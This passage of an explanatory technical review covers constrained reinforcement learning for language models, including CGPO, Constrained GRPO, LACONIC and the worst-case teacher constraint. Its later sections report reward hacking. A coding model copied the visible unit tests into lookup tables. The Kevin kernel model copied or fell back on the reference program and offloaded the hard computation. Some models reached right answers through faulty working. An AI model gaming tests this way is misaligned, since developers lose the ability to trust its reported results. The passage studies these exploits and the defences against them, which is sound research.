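Dai and colleagues applied their method to Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in three successive rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model to find new prompts that still produced harmful answers. Human evaluators found the resulting model both more helpful and less harmful, and it balanced the two better than a model trained on a fixed weighted sum. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a related preference dataset, also reports a fall in cost on adversarial prompts after this kind of training. A learned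 cost model measured that fall, so the result is weaker evidence than the human evaluations. Both studies concern safety in conversation and don't show how the training affects code and mathematics.

### Doing without multipliers

Xu, later the first author of the CGPO paper, developed Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization with Liang and Lan in *CRPO* (2020). It is called a primal method because it updates only the policy (the primal variable) and keeps no multipliers (the dual variables).

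CRPO checks the constraints before each update. If the policy meets them all, CRPO takes an ordinary step to increase the reward. If the policy violates one, CRPO takes a step to reduce the violation and ignores the reward for that update. In the three-round example, CRPO would reduce harmful responses in rounds 1 and 2 and return to helpfulness in round 3, with no penalty carried over because it has no multiplier.

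CRPO has a stronger theoretical guarantee on safety than the multiplier method it was compared with. For policies that use function approximation, as neural networks do, the bound on constraint violation after T updates shrinks in proportion to 1/√T with CRPO and 1/T^(1/4) with the multiplier method. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many updates with CRPO and 10,000 times as many with the multiplier method. The bounds on lost reward shrink at the same rate for both. These guarantees cover natural policy gradient, not PPO or GRPO, so they are only a rough guide to language models. CRPO still has to estimate the average cost, and a noisy batch can make it choose the wrong kind of update.

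Gao and colleagues use a similar switch to shorten mathematical reasoning. Their method, PALU, minimises the number of tokens allowed for each problem while keeping the share of correct answers above a floor, set at 80% in the main experiment. If the policy met the floor on a problem in the previous pass, PALU cuts the allowance for that problem. If not, it restores the full allowance. On a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, PALU reduced output length by 65% and improved accuracy by 15%, averaged over five benchmarks. The model was also training on mathematics with GRPO, so the gain in accuracy can't be attributed to the switch alone.

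CGPO keeps the idea of working without multipliers but applies its pass/fail checks to individual responses.

### How GRPO distorts the multipliers

GRPO is attractive for constrained training because it needs no value function. PPO with several constraints has to predict each cost as well as the reward, and the PPO baseline that Girgis and colleagues used for driving has a separate output for each. But simply adding multipliers to GRPO causes another problem.

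GRPO's usual normalisation can cancel the effect of a cost's multiplier if the reward and costs are first combined into one number for each response, *S* = λ_R *R* − Σ λ_k *C_k*. Suppose four answers to an easy problem are all correct and one of them is too long. With a multiplier of λ on length, the combined rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1 − λ. The advantages are then about 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, whether λ is 0.01 or 1. Because correctness doesn't vary within this group, the normalisation rescales the difference in length penalty to the same size whatever the multiplier.

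When several components vary, the general formula is:

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_R\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k\,\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{C_k,i}$$

Each *Z* is a separately normalised component, each σ in a numerator is that component's standard deviation in the group, and σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined reward. A component's effective weight therefore depends on its own standard deviation and on everything that goes into σ_S, including the other multipliers.

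Suppose a score for brevity has a standard deviation of 2 in some group, the costs for wrong answers and bad formatting each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the three vary independently. With every multiplier at 1, the combined standard deviation σ_S is 2.12, and the effective weights are 0.94 for brevity and 0.24 for each cost. Brevity counts four times as much as correctness although their multipliers are equal. Raising the multiplier on correctness to 8 increases σ_S to 4.5 and changes the effective weights as follows.

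| Component | Multiplier before | Effective weight before | Multiplier after | Effective weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 1 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Correctness | 1 | 0.24 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Format | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.11 |

In this group, formatting has lost more than half its weight, although its multiplier did not change, and brevity's weight shrinks in the same proportion. But on a problem where every answer is correct, correctness adds nothing to σ_S, and formatting keeps its weight of 0.24. A formatting error therefore counts more than twice as much on some problems as on others, depending on how much correctness varies among the answers.

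Girgis and colleagues fix this by reversing the order. They normalise the reward and each cost separately within the group and only then combine them:

$$A_i = \lambda_R\,Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \lambda_k\,Z_{C_k,i}$$

The effective weight of each component now equals its multiplier. In the group of four correct answers, a multiplier of 0.01 on length gives the long answer an advantage of −0.017 instead of −1.73. The components are still linked only because all the weights are scaled to add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others.

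Normalising each component removes its natural scale, so the update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly. A lone failure in a group of 16 has a normalised cost of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each failure when half the group fails. The larger value is useful against rare but serious failures, but it applies equally to a judge's occasional mistake.

### What Constrained GRPO achieved

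Girgis and colleagues first compared combining the reward and penalties before normalising with normalising each one before combining them. They used a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged. With each kind of failure limited to 1%, combining first pushed both failure rates almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small, and results differed more between runs. Normalising first let the failure rates rise towards their limits and made training steadier. In tests with fixed weights, combining first nearly eliminated visits to lava at a weight of 0.01. The arithmetic predicts this, because if no attempt in a group reaches the goal, the reward doesn't vary and even a tiny penalty determines the whole update.

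A driving benchmark directly compares fixed weights with constraints. The policy was a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and the constraints required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on drivable ground and travel in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. Before reinforcement learning, it stayed on drivable ground in 78.9% of the ordinary test scenes. GRPO with equal fixed weights reduced this to 62.5% or 66.1%, depending on the order of normalisation. Constrained GRPO with separate normalisation raised it to 92.8%, still below the 99% target. Its overall score of 0.774 was the best among the trained models on these scenes, but PPO with multipliers did slightly better on the harder, synthetic ones.

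The test closest to chat, code and mathematics uses GSM8K. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes with brevity as the reward and constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. The comparison includes GDPO, a version of GRPO that handles several rewards without multipliers. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

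| Model size | Required in training | PPO with multipliers | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, combined first | Constrained GRPO, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 60.4% (347) | 62.9% (297) | 64.0% (247) | 71.2% (293) |
| 3 billion | 90% | 64.2% (753) | 77.0% (330) | 75.1% (335) | 80.2% (350) |
| 7 billion | 95% | 89.1% (328) | 76.8% (127) | 73.1% (120) | 88.7% (257) |

Normalising first gave more correct answers than combining first at every model size. The difference was largest at 7 billion parameters, where combining first produced answers less than half as long and scored 15.6 points lower on correctness. A constraint should prevent the model from giving up correctness for shorter answers, but here it did so only with the corrected normalisation. PPO with multipliers did as well as normalising first at 7 billion parameters, with longer answers, but much worse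 at 3 billion.

None of the models reached the required correctness on the test problems, although they had met the limits on the training problems. The 3-billion-parameter model fell almost ten points short. A constraint that holds in training may therefore not hold on new problems, even of the same kind. The comparison also leaves out the models' scores before training, so it shows which method protected correctness best but not whether correctness rose or fell.

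### Limiting length

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewards correct answers and limits the average length of a response to a budget of *B* tokens. Responses to hard problems can exceed the budget if responses to easy ones stay under it.

The textbook Lagrangian worked badly here. It charges each response in proportion to its length, so while the multiplier is positive, shorter is always better, even for responses well within the budget. On one mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy during training plunged from 40% to 8% as responses shrank to fewer than 10 tokens. The model later recovered. LACONIC charges only for tokens over the budget:

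$$c = \max\!\left(\frac{L - B}{B},\, 0\right)$$

It also caps the multiplier so that a correct long answer never scores below a wrong short one. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens has a cost of 2. At a multiplier of 0.6, it would score 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, below the 0 for a short wrong answer. If no response can exceed 4,000 tokens, a cap of one third prevents this.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with a budget of 2,000 tokens. Its answers became 52% shorter, while its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Accuracy fell further on AIME, the hardest of the four, from 38.8% to 34.8%. On the larger Qwen3-8B, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 2.8 points lower than after ordinary GRPO and answers were 46% shorter.

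They also compared the constraint directly with a weighted reward by replacing the adaptive multiplier with fixed values. The table shows averages for DeepScaleR-1.5B over the same four benchmarks, with a budget of 1,000 tokens.

| Multiplier on length | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| fixed at 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| fixed at 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
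| fixed at 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| adaptive (LACONIC) | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The adaptive version was more accurate than the two smaller fixed weights and produced far shorter outputs. The largest fixed weight cut another 115 tokens but lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. None of the fixed weights offered a comparable trade-off, though the comparison covered only three values on a single small model.

LACONIC combines reward and cost before normalising, so it has the weakness that Girgis and colleagues describe. When all the answers to a problem are correct and some exceed the budget, any positive multiplier produces the same advantages. The method still works well with one constraint, perhaps because shorter answers do the least harm on problems where every answer is correct. Several competing constraints would be a harder test. On general knowledge and reasoning questions outside mathematics,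 accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary GRPO with 44% fewer tokens. The researchers did not test the method on code.

### Constraints on preference pairs

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* proposes MOPO, a constrained training method that needs no reward model. It learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one for each objective. The developer picks a primary objective, such as helpfulness, and sets a minimum for each secondary one, such as harmlessness. MOPO then maximises the primary objective while meeting those minimums, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Like DPO, it can use a fixed set of comparisons.

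On artificial problems with a known answer, MOPO recovered the Pareto front. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on MOPO, also reports tests with Llama-3.1-8B on assistant conversations and summaries of Reddit posts, and concludes that MOPO matched or surpassed its competitors on real data. The conference abstract of *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* makes the stronger claim that its models beat the baselines across the objectives. MOPO's performance held up on the tasks it trained for, as measured by rewards, but a preference pair records only people's opinion of a program or proof, not whether it is correct. If people preferred a tidy derivation with a missing minus sign to a correct one, a constraint that set a minimum on that preference would help preserve the error.

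## What do the judges check, and can a model pass them without doing the task?

In CGPO, a response must pass every judge for its task before a high reward model score counts in its favour. The judges check for things like a matching final answer or code that passes the unit tests, which a model can sometimes produce without doing the task. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, trained a small model on programming problems with the tests visible in the prompt. The model then passed the tests on 92% of new problems, but only 2% of its programs both passed the tests and passed a review by another language model.

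### Five tasks and three reward models

Xu and colleagues sort the prompts by task before training, either while collecting the data or by using a language model to classify them. Each task then gets its own reward model and judges.

| Task | Prompts | Reward model | Judges specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | conversations, trivia, science questions, harmless requests that sound dangerous | helpfulness | false refusal, and factuality for trivia and science |
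| Instruction following | synthetic prompts with checkable instructions | helpfulness | instruction checker |
| Mathematics and code | MATH, GSM8K, AQuA (algebra word problems), APPS (programming problems) | helpfulness | answer matching, unit tests |
| Engagement | real chatbot conversations | engagement | none |
| Harmful intent | prompts from the safety reward model's training data | safety | safety |

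Two of the tasks also have a style judge, and the false refusal judge serves one task besides general chat.

The helpfulness model is the 70-billion-parameter network that scored the answer 15 above the correct −15. It covers three tasks because Xu and colleagues saw a positive correlation among them and expected one model trained on blended data to do better than three separate ones. Mathematics and code therefore have no specialised reward model. CGPO treats them differently from chat mainly by using different judges, and also by setting looser limits on how far the policy may move.

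The safety reward model is much smaller, with 8 billion parameters, and was trained on human comparisons of responses to harmful prompts. Xu and colleagues consider its accuracy too limited to rely on alone, so they add a safety judge.

The engagement model is further removed from human opinion. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on real interactions to predict whether a user would respond favourably. Llama 3 then wrote four responses to each of 129,692 prompts, the classifier scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a preference pair for training the reward model. The engagement benchmark uses the same classifier, on prompts from the same collection of conversations. If the policy found a style that the classifier overrates, its benchmark score would rise too, so this benchmark can't reveal reward hacking.

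### Judges that run a program

The mathematics judge checks only the final answer, so a correct guess passes just as a solution does. AQuA's questions have five answer options, so if the prompt includes them, a blind guess passes about one time in five. A policy that solved half of these problems and guessed on the rest would pass 60% of them, and one in six of those passes would be a guess. The helpfulness model may also give a high score to whatever derivation the policy invented to go with the guess.

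The coding judge depends on its unit tests, and many wrong programs can pass a small set of tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, and the tests try 2, 7 and 8. A function that returns "no" for 8 and "yes" for every other number passes all three. More tests would catch it if they covered cases the policy can't anticipate.

The instruction checker handles more than 30 kinds of request, such as answering in two paragraphs, keeping to a length or including a keyword. For these requests, passing the check is nearly the same as meeting the requirement. Two paragraphs of nonsense would pass, but the reward model assesses the quality of the content, and this division works as intended.

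The benchmark score is hard to interpret because the training prompts may resemble the test. Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 write training prompts from 23 types of checkable instruction, inspired by the work behind IFEval, a benchmark that covers 25 such types. If the two lists largely overlap, a high IFEval score shows that the policy learned these types of instruction, but is weaker evidence that it can follow unfamiliar ones.

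### When a correct answer fails

Correct solutions that fail because of their format also affect what the policy learns. Suppose the policy writes four correct programs, each with a reward model score of 0.6, but two lack the code block that the judge requires, so their rewards drop to 0. If the trainer subtracts the average reward of 0.3, the properly formatted programs get +0.3 and the others get −0.3. Since all four programs work, this update only teaches the policy to put its code in a code block.

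This effect can be large. Before training, one of the small models used by Zimmer and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.5% on MATH and 0% on GSM-Symbolic, a set of variations on GSM8K problems. The grading script accepted only answers inside a "boxed" marker. Fine-tuning on correct solutions by a larger model raised the scores to 27.0% and 65.9%. Probably the small model could already solve many of the problems and training taught it to box the answer, since it is unlikely to have learned grade-school arithmetic from scratch in four passes through the data.

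The larger model, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, scored only 34.5% on MATH. Training capped responses at 512 tokens. If the evaluation used the same cap, it would have cut off long solutions before the boxed answer and marked them wrong.

A false failure is useful only if the policy can learn to avoid it. If the checker always requires a code block, the policy can learn to supply one. But if the checker matches text literally and its reference answers write one half sometimes as 1/2 and sometimes as 0.5, the policy cannot learn which form a given problem needs, so the failures become noise. This noise does little damage on easy problems, since a correct answer that fails one time in ten still receives a much higher average reward than a wrong one. On a hard problem where only one response in 16 is correct, a false failure on that response removes the only useful signal in the group.

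### Judges that ask a language model

CGPO uses language models to check for false refusals, factual errors and unsafe content, which a simple script cannot detect. The judge model reads the response inside a template. The trainer then compares the judge's probabilities for "pass" and "fail" as the next token and takes the more probable one as the verdict. If "pass" has a probability of 0.48 and "fail" 0.41, the response passes, and the narrow margin does not affect the training update.

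The false refusal judge is a language model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned to recognise refusals of innocent requests. Their examples of such requests include "How to kill the lights", which sounds violent but is about turning off the lights. The factuality judge is Llama 3 70B, which checks whether claims in a response contradict facts that the developers collected and verified beforehand. The safety judge is LlamaGuard2, an open model built to classify unsafe content.

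There is an obvious way to pass each of these judges without doing the task. A vague answer passes the factuality judge because it makes no definite claims that could contradict the verified facts. A policy that refuses everything always passes the safety judge. In general chat, the false refusal judge catches such a policy, but it doesn't catch vague answers because they aren't refusals. Only the helpfulness model could penalise vagueness, and it may or may not score a specific answer higher than a cautious one.

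A response fails if any of its judges fails it, so false failures accumulate. If two judges each wrongly fail 5% of good responses, and their mistakes are independent, almost 10% of good responses fail. The same rule makes it harder for a bad response to pass, but only when several judges check for the same fault. In CGPO the judges mostly check for different faults, so a response with a factual error that the factuality judge misses will usually pass.

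Xu and colleagues take the difference in precision into account. For mathematics, code and instruction following, they sample more responses per prompt and let the policy drift further from its starting model. For general chat, where the judges are less exact, they keep the policy closer to that model. This is sensible if the rule-based judges are precise. But if the policy can exploit the unit tests, the looser limit on code, which relies on those tests being precise, gives it more room to do so.

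### Right answers with wrong working

Zimmer and colleagues measured how often a model gets a right answer by faulty reasoning. They trained small "student" models with help from larger "teacher" models and reported two scores. Final answer correctness is the share of problems for which the boxed answer matches the reference. The reasoning success rate (RSR) is the share for which the answer matches and a judge, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, also finds no error in the working.

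The gap between the two scores shows how much faulty work the answer checker accepts. The table gives the share of final answers that are correct. The figure in brackets, calculated from the two scores, is the share of those correct answers whose working the judge did not accept. Imitation means fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions. The worst-case constraint, explained below, keeps the student close to the teacher.

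| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH | Llama-3.2-3B on MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 27.0% (9%) | 17.5% (22%) | 65.9% (15%) |
| GRPO, reward for the answer | 34.8% (21%) | 18.8% (31%) | 76.2% (16%) |
| GRPO with worst-case constraint | 34.9% (14%) | 20.5% (31%) | 76.1% (14%) |

On MATH, students trained on the final answer alone had faulty working behind a larger share of their correct answers than students trained to imitate the teacher. On the easier GSM-Symbolic problems, the two groups hardly differed. Even in the worst case, the judge accepted the working behind more than two thirds of the correct answers. Answer matching therefore rewards some faulty working, but most of the reward still goes to sound working.

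In one example, a 300-foot whale has four 45-inch remoras (fish that cling to larger animals) attached to it, and the question asks for the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the whale's. The remoras measure 15 feet in all, so the answer is 5%. The student trained with GRPO added their length to the whale's, divided 15 by 315, got 4.76% and rounded it to 5%. Zimmer and colleagues call this a learned rounding trick, but we can't tell from a single response, and it could equally be an ordinary mistake that happened to round to the right number.

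Another of their examples fits the label "reward hacking" less well. The student was asked how many boys were at school on a day with some absences. It miscalculated the number of girls present, never used that figure, and then worked out the number of boys correctly. The judge is right that the solution contains an error, but the student did solve the problem. RSR therefore counts some harmless errors along with answers that are correct only by accident.

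A human annotator checked 60 of the judge's verdicts without knowing which method had produced each solution, and agreed with all of them. With a sample this small, the judge's error rate could still be about 5%. The annotator checked only mathematics, so the code results below rely on a judge that nobody checked on code.

### Programs that copy their tests

For the code experiment, Zimmer and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B on about 4,000 problems from MBPP and APPS. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The prompt included the tests, as is usual for MBPP. The table shows the results on 500 MBPP test problems, whose prompts also included the tests.

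| Training | Passes the tests | Also passes the judge (RSR) | Accepted share of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 92.0% | 1.8% | 2% |
| GRPO with weak penalty (0.001) | 74.4% | 14.4% | 19% |
| GRPO with stronger penalty (0.01) | 50.4% | 34.0% | 67% |
| GRPO with worst-case constraint | 45.6% | 34.2% | 75% |

The student trained with plain GRPO had learned to copy the tests from the prompt into its program. The program can, for example, use them as a lookup table, returning the listed output whenever an input matches a listed one, and so pass without containing any general method. Out of 500 programs, 460 passed and the judge accepted 9. On pass rate alone, this student would look like the best of the four models by a wide margin.

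The penalty in the middle rows subtracts a fixed multiple of the student's divergence from the teacher, so it is the kind of weighted reward that constraints are supposed to improve on. With a multiple of 0.01, the penalty did as well on RSR as the constraint, with 170 accepted programs against 171, but it had 82 false passes against the constraint's 57. The contrast between 1.8% and 34.2% therefore shows the value of keeping the student near a competent teacher. It doesn't show that a hard constraint is much better than a well-chosen penalty. The developer has to find that penalty, though, and a multiple ten times smaller left most of the exploit in place.

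A simpler remedy would be to keep some of the tests out of the prompt, so that the model can't copy their expected outputs. HumanEval already withholds its unit tests, though its function descriptions may include an example or two. This makes HumanEval better evidence than MBPP that a method has improved coding.

### How the worst-case constraint works

The constraint uses the teacher's probabilities as a rough check on each step. Every token the student writes has a cost, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would have given it. The average cost has to stay within a limit *d* at every point in the response:

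$$\max_{T \ge 1}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \mu(a_t \mid s_t)\;\le\; d$$

Here μ is the teacher, *a_t* is token number *t*, and *s_t* is the prompt with the text before that token. The best-performing limit was −ln(1/4), or about 1.39. Under this limit, the teacher's probabilities for the tokens so far must have a geometric mean of at least 25% at every point in the response. A response that breaks the limit gets a penalty of −20, while a correct answer gets a reward of 1.

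Suppose a response begins with four tokens that each add 0.5 to the total, followed by a very unlikely one that adds 6. The average after five tokens is 1.6, which breaks the limit, and nothing the student writes afterwards can undo that. If the next 95 tokens add 0.1 each, the average over the whole response is only 0.175, and a penalty on that average would barely reflect the unlikely token. Zimmer and colleagues want to prevent a student from compensating in this way for a bad step with a lot of safe, predictable text.

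However, likely tokens early in a response can still compensate for an unlikely one later. If the same unlikely token comes after 100 tokens with a cost of 0.5 each, the average rises to just 0.55 and the response passes. The paper's proof allows a single token at position *k* to have a cost of up to *k* times the limit. At position 101 that is 140, far higher than the cost of any realistic token. Late in a long solution, only a sustained run of unlikely text could break the limit. The constraint is therefore much less likely to catch an error in the last line of a mathematical proof than one in the first, though either would invalidate the proof.

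The teacher's probabilities are also only a loose guide to whether a step is valid. Zimmer and colleagues compared responses with correct final answers, some whose working the judge accepted and some whose working it rejected. A randomly chosen accepted response has a better worst-case score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Valid but unusual steps can break the limit, and common mistakes that the teacher also tends to make can pass.

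Setting the limit too strictly also hurts performance. When Zimmer and colleagues required an average probability of 75%, the Qwen student's accuracy on MATH fell from 34.9% to 28.8%. They suggest that a small model forced to follow the teacher so closely can't search for simpler solutions that it could carry out itself.

The method needs a teacher that is stronger than the student and uses the same tokenizer. Such a teacher is easy to find when the student is a small model from a family with larger members, but harder when it is the developer's largest model.

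### Handing in the reference program

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, met a different set of exploits when they trained models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out heavy calculations on graphics processors. Each task supplies a working reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and asks for a version in CUDA, a language for programming the processor directly. The scoring script runs both programs on random inputs. If the outputs match, the score is:

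$$S = 0.3 + \frac{\text{time taken by the reference}}{\text{time taken by the new kernel}}$$

An incorrect kernel scores 0. Random inputs rule out a lookup table, but the model can see the reference program. An early, smaller model with 7 billion parameters often copied the reference or inherited its method. Sometimes it wrapped its own code in an error handler, which can let a program run the reference when the new code crashes.

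The scoring rule gives the model an incentive to copy the reference. A copy runs at the same speed as the reference, so it scores about 1.3 if the script doesn't detect the copying. A correct kernel that the model wrote itself scores 0.8 if it runs at half that speed, and one with a bug scores zero.

GRPO then magnifies the difference. If one of 16 responses is a copy and the other 15 are failed attempts, the copy's advantage is about 3.9 and each failed attempt's is about −0.26. Baronio and colleagues give this as the reason exploits spread when a task is too hard for the model. When no genuine attempt earns a reward, the update reinforces any exploit that does.

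Baronio and colleagues responded in part by starting from a more capable model, QwQ-32B, which could solve enough tasks legitimately to earn rewards. It still learned a subtler exploit. Some tasks ask for several operations merged into one efficient kernel, and the model would rewrite only the trivial ones, leaving the computationally intensive convolution to PyTorch. The output was correct and part of the code was new, but the model had skipped the part worth optimising. They then tightened the format check so that any response containing PyTorch's functional operators scored zero.

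Giving partial credit to kernels that merely compiled or ran also caused trouble, because the model then produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results. The final scoring rule gives no reward unless the output is correct, much as a CGPO judge cancels the reward of a response that fails its check.

Baronio and colleagues don't report how common the exploits were before and after the stricter check, so the evidence that it worked is indirect. On 100 new tasks, the final model produced at least one correct kernel for 82%, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B. Each model had 16 attempts per task, with eight rounds of revision in each. For 20% of the tasks, the final model's best kernel ran at least 1.5 times as fast as the reference. Copying the reference can't produce that speed-up, so at least part of the improvement is real.

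Kevin's developers added their check after studying how the model cheated, and it blocks the exploits they had found. Zimmer and colleagues' method uses the teacher's probabilities, so it needs no list of known exploits, but it shares the teacher's blind spots and rejects some work that doesn't cheat but looks unfamiliar. CGPO is closer to Kevin, since Xu and colleagues choose judges to cover known weaknesses in their reward models.

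Unlike the other two methods, CGPO uses a reward model to rank the responses that pass, and this model may score a general solution higher than a program that recognises its test inputs. This defence helps only if the policy also produces a general solution that passes. On a problem the policy cannot solve, the exploit may be the only response with a positive score.

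## Did CGPO prevent the loss of coding ability seen under PPO?

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, PPO training cut the model's scores on HumanEval and MBPP almost to zero when the prompt contained no worked examples, while two of CGPO's three variants raised both scores well above their starting level. With four worked examples in the prompt, the PPO model still solved about as many problems as before. PPO therefore probably changed how the model presented its code more than its ability to program. CGPO's judges prevented that change, but PPO was trained without their judgements, so the experiment doesn't show whether PPO would have done as well as CGPO with the same information.

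### The runs

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.0 70B with two passes through their supervised data, then trained it with DPO for 3,000 steps on all the preference pairs they had collected for the reward models. They call the result the warm-up model, and every PPO and CGPO run in the main comparison started from it.

Each of those runs lasted 600 update steps with a batch size of 1,024, and the researchers tested the policy every ten steps. They also extended the DPO training to 14,000 steps as another baseline.

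PPO used a single reward model, trained on the combined training data of CGPO's three reward models. This model scored the responses to every prompt, from small talk to programming problems. PPO used the same prompts as CGPO but no judges.

### CGPO's three update rules

The three variants of CGPO share the same prompts, reward models and judges, but differ in how they update the model from the scores and verdicts.

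CRPG is a policy gradient method, like PPO and GRPO. It first compares the reward model's score for a response *y* with its score for a fixed baseline response *ȳ* to the same prompt:

$$R_{\text{calib}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar{y})\big)$$

The baseline can be the preferred response from the training data or one written by the starting model. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the result is the probability that a labeller would prefer the new response to the baseline. It always lies between 0 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts than a raw score. CRPG then reduces the reward of responses that have drifted from the starting model and cancels it for any response that fails a judge:

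$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{calib}}(x,y)\cdot \max\!\left(1 - \dfrac{\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}},\; 0\right) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every judge} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Finally, it subtracts the average reward of the batch. Suppose a program scores one point above its baseline, which gives 0.73, and has used 40% of the permitted drift. Its reward is 0.73 × 0.6, or about 0.44. If the batch average is 0.30, its advantage is +0.14. If it had failed one unit test, its reward would be zero and its advantage −0.30. A program that passes its tests but has a reward of 0.20 gets an advantage of −0.10, so the update does not reinforce every program that passes.

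CRRAFT samples several responses to each prompt, discards those that fail a judge or drift too far, and fine-tunes the policy only on the highest-scoring response that remains. Better responses get more weight in the update.

CODPO forms a preference pair from the highest-scoring sampled response that passes and the lowest-scoring one that fails. It then applies the DPO loss with an extra term meant to keep the preferred response from becoming less likely. If every response passes, the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. If none passes, CODPO skips the prompt.

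### Scores on code and mathematics

The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at the end of its training.

| Test | Supervised | Warm-up | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, no examples | 9 | 15 | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 62 | 70 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| MBPP, no examples | 50 | 51 | 49 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
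| MBPP, four examples | 55 | 57 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| MATH | 44 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| GSM8K | 86 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 93 | 92 | 90 |

The fair baseline for PPO is the warm-up model. After PPO, the HumanEval score without examples fell from 15% to 0.6%, or one correct answer out of 164 problems. The MBPP score fell from 51% to 0.2%, which is one correct answer if the evaluation used the 500 problems that Austin and colleagues set aside for testing, or two if it used all 974.

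PPO's coding scores collapsed only when the prompt contained no examples. With four examples, PPO gained five points on MBPP and lost four on HumanEval, a loss of six or seven problems. CRRAFT lost two points on the same test and CODPO lost three. In mathematics, PPO gained two points on MATH and three on GSM8K.

### A change of format or a loss of skill?

Xu and colleagues describe the collapse as severe reward hacking. A change in the format of the model's answers explains the scores better than a loss of programming skill, although this is an inference from the table.

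The clearest evidence that the PPO model could still code is that its MBPP score rose from 0.2% to 62% when it was given four worked examples. Four short programs can show a model how to lay out its answer, but they can hardly teach it Python. If the model had lost the skill, it should have scored badly both with and without the examples.

The drop was also too large to be explained by a loss of skill. HumanEval and MBPP include many very easy problems, and a model that had become worse at programming would still solve some of them. A score of one out of 164 on HumanEval suggests that nearly every answer failed for the same reason, such as a format that the scoring script couldn't read.

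The other models show that the score without examples can change greatly while the score with examples does not. Between 3,000 and 14,000 steps of DPO, the HumanEval score without examples rose from 15% to 59%, but the score with four examples stayed at 70%. The supervised model had a similar gap between the two scores before any preference training. Across all seven models, HumanEval scores range from 62% to 71% with examples and from 0.6% to 76% without them.

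A reward model could plausibly cause such a change by scoring answers higher when they split a program into pieces with explanation in between. A person could still assemble the program, but a script that runs only the first block of code would fail it. The reward model might also give higher scores to answers with introductions so long that they reach the length limit before the function is complete. Both explanations are guesses, because the paper's examples of response pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly do not come from the PPO run.

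Someone with access to the model could settle the question by reading the 163 failed HumanEval answers, copying out any code by hand and running the unit tests on it. If most of the programs passed, PPO would have changed only how the model presented its code. If the programs were complete but wrong, the model would have become worse at programming in a way that examples in the prompt somehow repair. If the answers only described a program, the model would still have the skill but would no longer use it when asked, which is a loss for anyone who wants working code.

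Reading the answers and knowing whether the measured reward rose would also help to decide whether "reward hacking" is the right name. For PPO, Xu and colleagues plot benchmark scores during training, not the reward on coding prompts. The reward probably rose, since the model improved at chat, instruction following and mathematics. That makes this collapse different from the PPO failures that Lin and colleagues described, in which the reward dropped and the model wrote broken sentences.

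The same reasoning applies to CGPO's gains. CRPG raised the HumanEval score by 61 points without examples, the largest improvement in the table, but by only one point with four examples. CGPO's coding judge requires a code block, so training directly rewarded the policy for using one, and this habit probably accounts for most of the 61 points. By the end of training, CRPG scored slightly higher without examples than with them on both coding tests, so it no longer needed examples to show it the format.

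With examples in the prompt, CRPG and PPO tie on MBPP, and CRPG leads by five points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Two equally good models could easily differ by five points if each attempted a separate set of that size and difficulty. Both models attempted the same problems, which reduces the role of chance, but the table is still weak evidence that CRPG made the model better at coding than PPO did.

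The tie on MBPP may hide a small difference in coding ability, because some of the problems are faulty and even a capable model can fail them. Austin and colleagues found ambiguous descriptions and functions with unusual inputs, such as a list and its length as separate arguments. When they corrected 100 problems by hand, the share their model solved rose from 63% to 79%.

### What happened without the judges

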